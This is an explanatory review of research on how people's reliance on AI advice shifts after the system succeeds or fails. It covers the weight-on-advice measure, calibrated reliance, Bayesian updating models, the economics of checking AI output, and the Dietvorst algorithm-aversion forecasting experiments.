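# How people's reliance on AI advice changes after successes and failures

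## What reliance on AI advice is and how it is measured

People rely on advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they follow its recommendation, give it some weight, or hand the decision over to the system. For example, a doctor who reads a scan and then checks what the software flagged must decide how far to follow it, and a loan officer must decide how much weight to give a computed credit score. Most of what researchers know about these choices comes from experiments in which they set how often the system is right and count how often people follow it. Much of the work concerns learning, because people seldom know beforehand how good a system is. They judge it, accurately or not, by seeing it succeed and fail.

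### Trust and reliance

Researchers usually distinguish trust from reliance the way Lee and See did in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of how people use automated machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person relying on the agent has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which an experimenter can observe. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not switch it on because there is no time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

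People can also rely on an adviser they do not trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

The reliance or trust people report is only loosely related to how often they follow AI advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants had an automated aid for identifying colours, and its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100%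 to 50% for the other. Participants' use of the aid rose and fell with its reliability, but the trust they reported did not differ between the groups at any stage. The trust questions may have been too coarse to detect a difference, but a researcher who had only those answers would have missed that participants had adjusted to the aid's reliability.

People can also rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on AI, apparently because social barriers made the experts harder to approach.

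### Learning about the world and learning about the adviser

Advice can change what a person believes about the question at hand, and the outcome can then change what they think of the adviser. For example, someone who thinks rain is unlikely might see a forecast of rain and pack an umbrella. If the day stays dry, they might think less of the forecaster.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 89 participants. In each trial, participants looked at a field of blue and orange dots and marked on a slider what share was blue. They then saw a computer program's estimate and answered again. Finally, they saw the true proportion, with shading to show how far off each answer had been. Participants could learn about the dots between their first and second answers. After seeing the true proportion, they could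 also learn about the program and their own skill, and use what they learned in the next trial.

The two kinds of learning affect each other, because a person's opinion of the adviser affects how far the next piece of advice moves them. An ideal reasoner would use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, for both. The two are also hard to separate completely, because advice far from a person's own estimate may make them doubt the adviser, or themselves, before they see any outcome. But an experiment that never reveals the right answers cannot show how people respond to success and failure themselves.

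### The judge-advisor design

The dot task follows a pattern that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is the person who decides, and the "advisor" is whoever or whatever supplies the advice. The judge gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. With numerical answers, researchers can then calculate the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

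weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, an algorithm estimates 140, and the participant settles on 112. The advice was 40 coins above the first guess, and the participant moved 12 coins toward it, so the weight on advice is 12/40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

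A weight of about 0.3 is typical. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The usual benchmark is 50%, because the average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than a single estimate. That benchmark suits an adviser about as good as the person being advised, but the argument for averaging does not justify a weight of 50% for a system that is far more or far less accurate than its user.

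If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula's denominator is zero and the weight can't be calculated, even though the agreement may have made the person much surer of the answer. The weight can also be negative. If the participant with the coin jar had gone down to 90 after seeing 140, it would have been −0.25. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, 2.67% of answers had weights below 0 or above 1, and the researchers followed common practice by changing these weights to 0 or 1, whichever was nearer.

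Averaging the weight on advice across trials can also mislead. As Love and colleagues point out, a participant who ignores the advice on seven trials out of ten and adopts it fully on the other three has a mean weight of 0.3, but never moved 30% of the way. Such behaviour is common, and plots of individual answers tend to show peaks at 0, at 1 and somewhere between. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, therefore split advice-taking into two steps. The judge first decides quickly whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then works out how far to move only if compromising. A fall in the mean weight after an AI error could therefore come from people who still compromise but move less, or from people who have stopped considering the advice at all.

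### Other measures of reliance

Before a round of forecasts, experiments often have participants choose whether their bonus will depend on the accuracy of an algorithm or of a human, who may be the participant. The bonus gives people a reason to choose carefully, but the choice is binary, so it doesn't distinguish someone who slightly prefers their own forecasts from someone who thinks the algorithm is worthless.

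Many real recommendations are yes-or-no, such as whether to approve a loan, and for these researchers count how often people accept the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the two usual formulas. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. The two can differ widely. If a user agrees with the system from the start on 12 cases out of 20 and switches on 4 of the remaining 8, the agreement fraction is 80% and the switch fraction is 50%. In 12 of the 16 matching decisions, the user had already chosen the same answer before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore insist on recording a first answer, because without it nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or already agreed with it. Recording it makes a study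 less realistic, because many products show the AI's answer straight away.

Delegation goes further than taking advice because the person lets the system's output stand as the decision. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had participants choose between accepting the AI's output and acting on their own. They distinguish this from consultation, in which a person asks for ideas but keeps control, for example by requesting a travel plan and rewriting half of it. A refusal to delegate is ambiguous because it may reflect a low opinion of the system or a high opinion of oneself. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use often has no single moment of acceptance, since the user rewords the question, refines the output and combines pieces of several replies.

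One measure of reliance is how much people are willing to pay to use an AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the chance to use one on a task that paid $0.50 for success. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and got the tool. The bid affects whether participants buy the tool but not the price they pay, so their best strategy is to bid what it is worth to them. A bid of $0.25 suggests that the bidder expects at least an even chance of success. This assumes that the bidder is indifferent to risk and does not mind the effort, either of which may be false.

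Researchers can also ask participants how likely the AI's next answer is to be right and how sure they are of their own. Biswas and colleagues collected such beliefs separately from delegation, as did *The Belief Update Gate* (2026). A stated probability is the easiest measure to compare with what an ideal reasoner would believe, but people may not act on the number they report.

### Why two measures of the same person can disagree

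Whether a person appears to rely on AI advice can depend on how reliance is measured. Suppose a woman thinks that an AI tool is right 70% of the time and that she is right 80% of the time. When asked, she says she is fairly confident in the tool. When her pay depends on the answers, she uses her own instead of delegating to the tool. But when she makes numerical estimates, she moves them partway toward the tool's, because combining two imperfect estimates is often more accurate than using one. Her behaviour is consistent, but a researcher who measured delegation would record her as rejecting AI advice, while one who measured changes in her estimates would record her as using it.

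The amount people pay for advice does not always match how much they rely on it. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants stock-price forecasts and observed how they used them. Participants paid the most for forecasts from an algorithm, which were no more accurate than the others, but relied on them only as much as on forecasts from financial experts.

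Stated preference is no better a guide to reliance. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people forecasting world events preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. The advice's distance from the person's own forecast and the adviser's confidence mattered more.

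A newer experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much they would donate to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest decided alone. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed how much they chose to donate. The donation question has no correct answer, so the result may not apply to questions where the adviser can be wrong.

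### Overreliance, underreliance and calibrated reliance

The measures described so far show how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should, which depends on whether the advice is right.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Justified reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Justified rejection |

A person's reliance on AI advice is calibrated when they rely on it more in cases where it is more likely to be right. A high average rate of following advice is not evidence of calibration. Suppose three users each face the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and in every case their first answer differs from the AI's. The AI is right in 80 of the cases, and each user follows the AI 80 times.

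| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct final answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 60 |

Three users could each follow an AI's advice 80% of the time but differ in how well they judge it. User A tells good advice from bad perfectly, user B is equally likely to follow right and wrong advice, and user C follows the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right. To capture such differences, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two separate rates: how often people switch to right advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they keep a right first answer against wrong advice. User B scores 80% on the first and 20% on the second.

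*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) repeats a common definition of appropriate reliance, under which people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. By this definition, following wrong advice is always "overreliance", but that label depends on hindsight. If the AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could spot, the best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the AI or the person's own judgment, and accept the errors.

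Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the common definition can suggest a user relies too much on AI when relying on it more would improve their results. For example, a fourth user might follow the same AI in 90 of the 100 cases, picked at random. On average, this user follows 18 wrong recommendations, rejects 8 right ones, and gets 74 cases right. Most of the errors count as overreliance, but the user would have got 80 cases right by following the AI every time.

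They separate two losses. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, compared with a rational person who has the same information. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Users A and B follow the AI equally often, so the whole gap between their scores comes from discrimination loss. The two losses also need different remedies. A record of the AI's accuracy might help someone who misjudges how good it is overall, but would not by itself help them spot the cases where its advice is bad.

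Research does not yet fully reflect these distinctions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether reliance was appropriate, and excluded those that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Thirteen measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance. Twenty had novice participants. Most scored each interaction separately, and Raees and Papangelis note that few studies track how reliance develops over time.

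### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that is at least as accurate, or to give the human's forecast more weight. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it, and researchers associate it especially with people who have just seen the algorithm make a mistake.

Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when people believe it comes from an algorithm than when they believe it comes from other people. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) observed it in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. They asked participants how many people were in a photograph and presented identical advice as either an algorithm's output or the average guess of 5,000 people.

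Some of the conflict may come from how studies measure reliance. In earlier studies where people forecast from a set of cues, they preferred algorithms before seeing outcomes and human judgement afterwards. Studies where people extended a time series, such as a run of past sales figures, found the reverse. But the cue studies asked people to choose between forecasts, while the time-series studies measured how much advice changed people's forecasts. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets (2025) asked people to choose in a time-series task as well, and the discrepancy disappeared.

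## Theory: how a Bayesian user would update after successes and failures

A person who stops using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake may be overreacting, or may have learned something important. To tell the difference, researchers need a standard for how much one mistake should change the person's mind. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, applied to a prior belief, a piece of evidence and an assumption about how the evidence arose.

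### Counting successes and failures

The simplest Bayesian model, called the Beta-binomial model, assumes that an AI system has a fixed chance of answering correctly, which the user does not know, and that each answer is independent of the last. The user's belief about that chance is a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) interprets α as the number of successful interactions a person expects beforehand and β as the number of unsuccessful ones. A user with the prior Beta(8, 2) therefore thinks as if they had already seen the system succeed eight times and fail twice. They then add 1 to α after each success and 1 to β after each failure.

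The user's estimate of the system's accuracy is the mean, m = α/(α + β), and the total count, n = α + β, measures how firmly they hold it. One more outcome changes the mean by these amounts:

rise after a success = (1 − m)/(n + 1)

fall after a failure = m/(n + 1)

A user with a Beta(8, 2) prior estimates a 0.80 probability that the AI's advice is correct. A success raises the estimate to 9/11, or 0.818, and a failure lowers it to 8/11, or 0.727. Each outcome counts as one case, but the failure moves the estimate four times as far because the user already expected a success.

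If a Bayesian user expects the AI to be right with probability m, a failure lowers their estimate of its accuracy by m/(1 − m) times as much as a success raises it. At 50% the two changes are equal, at 95% the fall is 19 times the rise, and below 50% the rise is larger. This holds whatever the shape of the user's prior, because a user who could predict that the next outcome would on average lower their estimate should have lowered it already. An 80% chance of a rise therefore has to balance a 20% chance of a fall four times as large. So when people in an experiment react more strongly to an AI's failures than to its successes, that is not by itself evidence of bias.

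A single large drop is not evidence of bias either, because the user may have a weak prior. Someone with the prior Beta(0.8, 0.2) expects 80% accuracy but is very unsure of that estimate, and one failure should lower it to 40%. With the prior Beta(80, 20), the estimate should fall only to 79.2%. Detecting bias requires comparing reactions to failure and success. If a failure lowers a user's estimate from 80% to 40%, a success from the same 80% starting point should raise it to 90%. A user whose estimate would rise only to 82% is not following Bayes' rule from any prior. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) allows for such users by letting a failure add more than 1 to the count. If a failure counts double and n is 10, failures change the estimate more than successes whenever the user expects more than about 35% accuracy. With equal counting, the threshold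 is 50%.

The rise after a success and the fall after a failure always add up to 1/(n + 1), so researchers can use the total to measure how firmly a person holds a belief. Biswas and colleagues asked participants how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. A participant who said 82% and 73% would have a gap of 9 points, which corresponds to an n of about 10. The researchers then compared each real change in belief with the Bayesian step and found that participants' beliefs moved about half as far.

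As n grows, each new outcome changes the estimate less. After ten real cases, a user who began with Beta(8, 2) should give the prior and the ten outcomes equal weight. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect the final estimate. Nine successes and one failure lead to 17/20, or 85%, whether the failure comes first or last, although an early failure causes a bigger drop when it happens.

The model treats all failures alike, but some failures should sometimes change an ideal user's beliefs more than others. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be good (right on 99% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones) or poor (right on 80% and 50%). A mistake on a hard question lowers the probability that the system is good from 50% to 38%, while a mistake on an easy question lowers it to 5%. Losing trust after an absurd error can therefore be reasonable. But this assumes that questions that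 are easy for people are also easy for the system, which may be false for an AI.

### How much weight to give a numerical estimate

A belief about accuracy does not by itself determine how much to rely on advice, because that also depends on how good the user is. For numerical estimates, the best weight follows from the size of each party's errors. Suppose that a user's errors have a standard deviation (a typical size) of 20 and the adviser's have one of 10, that neither party tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. If the user gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of the final estimate's error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

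(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²

This is smallest when

w = user's error variance / (user's error variance + adviser's error variance)

which here is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 8.9, so it is better than the adviser alone even though the user is much worse than the adviser. With a weight of 0.5 the figure would be 11.2, and with the typical weight of about 0.3 it would be 14.3, so in both cases the user would do better to adopt the advice outright. The user does not need to know the best weight precisely. Any weight between 0.6 and 1 does at least as well as the adviser alone.

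Numerical advice is seldom exactly right, so the user learns from the size of each error. Suppose the adviser's first ten squared errors average 100 and the next forecast is off by 30. The average rises to about 173, and the best weight to put on the advice falls from 0.8 to 0.7. By this standard, an error three times the usual size justifies relying on the adviser a little less, but not ignoring it.

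The best weight also varies from case to case. If the user knows something about a case that the algorithm does not, and this lowers their own standard deviation from 20 to 5, the best weight on the advice drops from 0.8 to 0.2. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people instead tend to use much the same weight in every case, whether or not they have such knowledge.

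When the errors are correlated, the formula needs another term. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) sets out the general solution, which Bates and Granger published in 1969. For one user and one adviser it is

w = (user's error variance − C) / (user's error variance + adviser's error variance − 2C)

where C is the covariance, the correlation between the errors multiplied by both standard deviations. In the running example, a correlation of 0.3 raises the best weight from 0.8 to 0.89, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1. Above that, the user should move past the advice. If the user guesses 100, the adviser says 140 and the correlation is 0.7, the best final estimate is about 147, because the user's guess is now mainly a clue to the direction in which both of them have erred. As the previous section explained, researchers often trim weights above 1, which would hide this kind of reasoning.

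The user's and the AI's errors are often correlated because both have seen some of the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models both as averaging pieces of evidence from a common pool, and defines overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the user already has. Suppose an AI has used everything a doctor knows about a patient, plus three times as much other evidence. Its error variance is then a quarter of the doctor's, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The best weight on the AI is 1, because its answer already includes everything the doctor knows.

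A doctor who did not realise this would use the weight for independent errors, 0.8, and count their own evidence twice. Amin and colleagues show that this double counting can make an informative AI harmful. Advice can never make decisions worse on average for a Bayesian user who understands the overlap. If the user ignores it, a weak AI with moderate overlap makes decisions worse than no AI, and with high overlap it is always best for either the person or the AI to decide alone.

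Correlated errors also limit what a user can gain by consulting several AI systems. According to *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), the average of n equally good estimates has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times that of a single estimate, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging ten systems reduces the variance by 45%, and averaging more systems cannot reduce it by more than 50%.

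### Which answer to follow on a yes-or-no question

On a yes-or-no question, the user can't compromise between their own answer and the AI's, so they should follow whichever is more likely to be right. Guo and colleagues use this rule to define a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the party that is better on average. The benchmark is the score from picking the better party in each case, using all the information available. The difference between the two scores is the most that a person and an AI can gain by working together.

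Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a user is right 70% of the time. The user knows the answer for certain in a quarter of cases and is right 60% of the time in the rest. If they can tell which cases are which, and the AI is equally accurate on both kinds, they can keep their own answer when they are certain and follow the AI otherwise. They would then be right 85% of the time, 5 points more than if they always followed the AI.

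Under this rule, a small change in belief can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a user has the prior Beta(8, 2), which puts the AI's accuracy at 80%, and thinks they are right 75% of the time. They should follow the AI at the start. One failure lowers their estimate of the AI to 72.7%, below their estimate of themselves, so they should stop following it. If the AI then succeeds twice, they should start following it again. An experimenter who recorded only the user's choices might conclude that a single error had destroyed the user's trust, when their estimate had fallen by only about 7 points.

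The recovery depends on the user seeing how the AI's answers turn out while they are not using it. If they stop checking, their belief stays at 72.7% no matter how much the system improves. A user who expects many more cases therefore has a reason to keep trying a system that looks slightly worse than they are, because what they learn can improve their later decisions.

### When to check the system's work

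A user can also let the AI do the task and then check the result. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of an error × cost of a missed error × chance that the check catches it > cost of checking

Suppose an AI's draft contains an error 5% of the time, a missed error takes 200 minutes to fix later, and a check catches 80% of errors. A check then saves 8 minutes on average (0.05 × 0.8 × 200), so a five-minute check is worth doing. If the error rate falls to 1%, the average saving is 1.6 minutes and the same check is not worth doing. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) calculates a fuller version of this comparison, called the "verification surplus". It subtracts the effort of redoing the task from the value of catching an error, and allows for the chance that the person's own attempt also fails. In the paper's model, a tiny difference in how well a worker can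 detect errors may change whether it is best to do the task by hand, delegate it and check, or delegate it without checking.

The checking rule assumes that a user who doesn't check the AI's answer will accept it, but they might instead reject it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives the best policy for a user who can accept, reject or check an answer, assuming the check is always right. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as doing 20 checks and rejecting a right one is as bad as doing 5, the user should accept answers that are more than 95% likely to be right, reject those that are less than 20% likely to be right, and check the rest.

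The user must also decide how long to spend on a check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance that an existing error remains unfound shrinks steadily with time. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses the user 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that threshold, a tenfold rise in the error rate justifies about 12 more minutes of checking. The best policy leaves errors in 0.85% of finished drafts, whether the AI errs in 5% of drafts or 50%. A more accurate system therefore saves its users time, but it does not reduce the errors they miss until it is accurate enough to need no checking.

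Lijo also shows that users lose more time by trusting a system too much than by trusting it too little. If the AI errs in more than 8.5% of drafts, a user who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but missed errors turn that saving into an overall loss of 33.5 minutes. A user who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses 7 minutes.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, which checked drafts containing nine figures each. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft than when it had the true rate, and the share of drafts in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. As the stated error rate rose, the reviewer switched from checking almost nothing to checking everything, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. The experiment had no human participants, so it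 does not show that people behave this way.

### Learning about an adviser without seeing outcomes

In many settings, users find out the right answer late or never, but they can still learn something from whether the AI agrees with them. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right 80% of the time, the user is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of cases, and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. They therefore agree in 62% of cases, and when they do, the AI is right 56/62, or about 90%, of the time. They disagree in the other 38% of cases. The AI alone is right in 24% of all cases and the user alone in 14%, so when they disagree, the AI is right 24/38, or about 63%, of the time.

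Agreement between independent sources can be very strong evidence. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient, it is 83%.

A user who knows their own accuracy can also work backwards from the agreement rate to the AI's accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the agreement rate for independent judgments as ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the two accuracies. Rearranging it gives

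AI's accuracy = (agreement rate + user's accuracy − 1) / (2 × user's accuracy − 1)

With an agreement rate of 62% and a user accuracy of 70%, the estimate of the AI's accuracy is 0.32/0.4, or 80%, which is correct. But in this example, the user would need about nine times as many cases as someone who sees the outcomes to estimate the AI's accuracy equally well. A user who is only guessing, with an accuracy of 50%, can learn nothing about the AI's accuracy this way, because the denominator is zero.

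Users can learn how accurate an AI is faster if they consider how sure they were of their own answers. If a user is 95% sure of an answer and an AI with 80% accuracy disagrees, the AI has a 17% chance of being right. If the user is 55% sure, the AI has a 77% chance. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people without feedback hold a disagreement against an adviser more when they felt confident. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes held more dots, and even those who never learned the right answers could tell more accurate advisers from less accurate ones.

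*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) examines the philosopher Erik Olsson's model of testimony, in which a user learns about the world and about the adviser at the same time. Suppose a user gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and their belief about an AI's accuracy is Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 80%. If the AI then asserts the claim, in this model the user's belief in the claim should rise to 31%, and their estimate of the AI's accuracy should fall to 75.5%. If the claim is true, the user now trusts the AI less because of a correct answer. A user who is confidently mistaken about a whole subject can therefore lose trust in a good adviser, and only outcomes would correct them.

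All of this depends on the AI's and the user's errors being independent. The table shows what happens if the AI stays 80% accurate and the user 70%, but they are wrong together more often.

| Cases in which both are wrong | Agreement rate | AI right when they agree | AI right when they disagree | AI accuracy the user would infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (independent errors) | 62% | 90% | 63% | 80% |
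| 8% | 66% | 88% | 65% | 90% |
| 20% (the user shares every AI error) | 90% | 78% | 100% | 150% |

Two extra shared errors in every hundred cases are enough to make the AI look 90% accurate. If the user shares all the AI's errors, the formula gives an impossible answer, and the AI is right slightly less often when the two agree than it is on average.

In practice, people's judgments and an AI's are not always independent. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, with recommendations from an AI. The participants were right 61% of the time and the AI 76%, so independent judgments would have agreed in 55.7% of cases. The actual rate was 62.5%. A participant who assumed independence and used that rate to estimate the AI's accuracy would have put it at 107%. Errors will tend to coincide if some photographs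 are easy for both the participants and the AI and others are hard for both, even if they make mistakes for different reasons.

### Systems that change and systems with many uses

The Beta-binomial model assumes that the system's accuracy never changes, but developers often replace AI systems. Suppose a user has seen 80 successes and 20 failures when a new version arrives. If they give the old cases full weight and the new version gets its first ten answers right, their estimate rises only from 80% to 81.8%. If they count each old case as a tenth of a case, their belief starts at Beta(8, 2), and the same ten successes raise their estimate to 90%.

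Giving old cases less weight helps the user notice an improvement sooner, but also makes the user more easily misled by luck. One failure of the new version would lower the estimate by 7.3 percentage points with the discounted record and by 0.8 with the full one. The right discount depends on how much the new version is likely to differ from the old. Discounting alone leaves the user's estimate at 80% until new outcomes arrive. If new versions are usually better than old ones, a Bayesian user should also raise the estimate on hearing of the release.

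When changes are gradual or unannounced, the user can discount old evidence slightly after every case. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) describes several models with such a "forgetting" factor. If the user multiplies the counts of successes and failures by 0.95 before adding each new outcome, their total levels off at 20, so the user never becomes certain and new outcomes can always change their estimate. For numerical forecasts, *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors* (2015) applies a similar discount to old squared errors. With a factor of 0.9, an error from ten forecasts ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. Forecasters also use a rolling window, which drops everything before a certain date. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) warns that too short a window makes the estimated weights noisy.

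Someone who uses one system for several kinds of task should carry over part of the evidence from one task to another if they think that some systems are better than others across the board. Biswas and colleagues tested people on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and assumed that a rational user would start afresh with each, which is right only if success at one task carries no information about success at another. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot translate 18 sentences out of 20 correctly might count each sentence as a fifth of a case when first asking it to write code. Starting from Beta(1, 1), a prior that treats every accuracy as equally likely, they would expect its code to be right 77% of the time instead of 50%. Carrying over some belief can therefore be rational, although a user can carry over too much.

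### Systems that rarely fail

A user needs to check many cases to learn that a system is very reliable. If they check k cases and find no errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/k. After 100 correct answers in a row, that upper bound is still nearly 3%. To bring it below 0.1%, the user needs about 3,000 error-free cases. A Bayesian who starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior needs almost exactly the same number.

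If a system failed once in every thousand cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After one error, the user needs about 4,700 cases to be equally confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Cases the user did not check provide no information about errors, and imperfect checks provide less than perfect ones. If checks catch only 80% of errors, the user needs about 3,750 cases with no detected errors.

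The checking rule is hard to apply because a user can learn that a system no longer needs checking only by checking it. In Lijo's example, where the threshold is 0.85%, that means checking 352 drafts and finding no errors. Checking 3,000 cases at five minutes each would take 250 hours, and much of that evidence would lose its value after a major update. Few individuals could do this alone, so for very reliable systems they have to depend on records that pool many people's cases, or on tests by the developer or someone else.

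### Where the standard runs out

Every calculation above assumes something about how the AI produces its advice, such as a fixed accuracy or independent errors. Kovach and colleagues point out that when users do not know how a system generates its advice, no single Bayesian response is correct. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 60% chance that the person in a photograph is over 21, and the AI says "more likely over 21". If the participant assumes that the AI is four times as likely to say this about someone over 21 as about someone under 21, they should raise their estimate to 86%. If they suspect that the AI is reacting to features they have already noticed, they should stay at 60%. If they think that this kind of photograph tends to fool the AI, they might reasonably lower their estimate to 43%.

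With enough freedom to choose such assumptions, Bayes' rule can justify a move from any belief short of certainty to any other, but it rules out a change of mind by someone who was completely certain. Participants often moved a long way from extreme beliefs when the AI contradicted them, which is one reason Kovach and colleagues also tested non-Bayesian rules. Telling users the AI's overall accuracy narrows the range of reasonable responses but still leaves more than one, because users can't tell from an average how the AI's errors relate to their own.

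Seeing outcomes does not fully remove the problem. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the AI answered exactly nine of the ten image questions correctly, and the researchers placed the one error at random. Their benchmark treated each answer as an independent draw, so a participant who saw the error should have lowered their estimate of the AI's accuracy. But a participant who knew that the sequence contained exactly one error should have raised their estimate for the remaining questions to 100%, because no errors remained.

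## Forecasting experiments: giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. In five experiments, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose whether to bet on a statistical model or on a person, usually themselves. The model was more accurate in every experiment, but most participants who had seen its forecasts bet on the person.

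### The five experiments

In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a Master of Business Administration (MBA) course. They used real applicants' test scores, interviews, work experience and other details to forecast each applicant's percentile rank among their classmates. The researchers told them that analysts had built a model using the same types of information from the records of hundreds of past students.

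The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers. A third made forecasts and saw the model's as well, and the fourth had no practice round. Everyone then made one choice between using their own forecasts and using the model's to set their bonus for all of the next ten applicants. The bonus paid $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

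The other studies changed one part of this design or another:

- Study 2 (206 people) showed everyone both sets of forecasts and varied the payment rule.
- Study 4 (354 people) had participants choose between the model and an earlier participant, instead of themselves.
- Studies 3a (410 people) and 3b (1,036 people) ran online with a different task. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. They had ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast.

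In the practice round of Study 1, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average and participants' by 27. The gap was much wider in the airline task, where the model was off by about 4.3 ranks and participants by 8.4. Of the 741 participants across the five studies who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 (82%) saw the model make the smaller average error.

*An example data analysis* reanalyzes the original data from Study 1, and *Reproducing the original findings* does the same for Study 3b. Both give the number of people in each group who bet on the model.

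| Forecasts seen in practice | Bet on the model, Study 1 (MBA) | Bet on the model, Study 3b (airline) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

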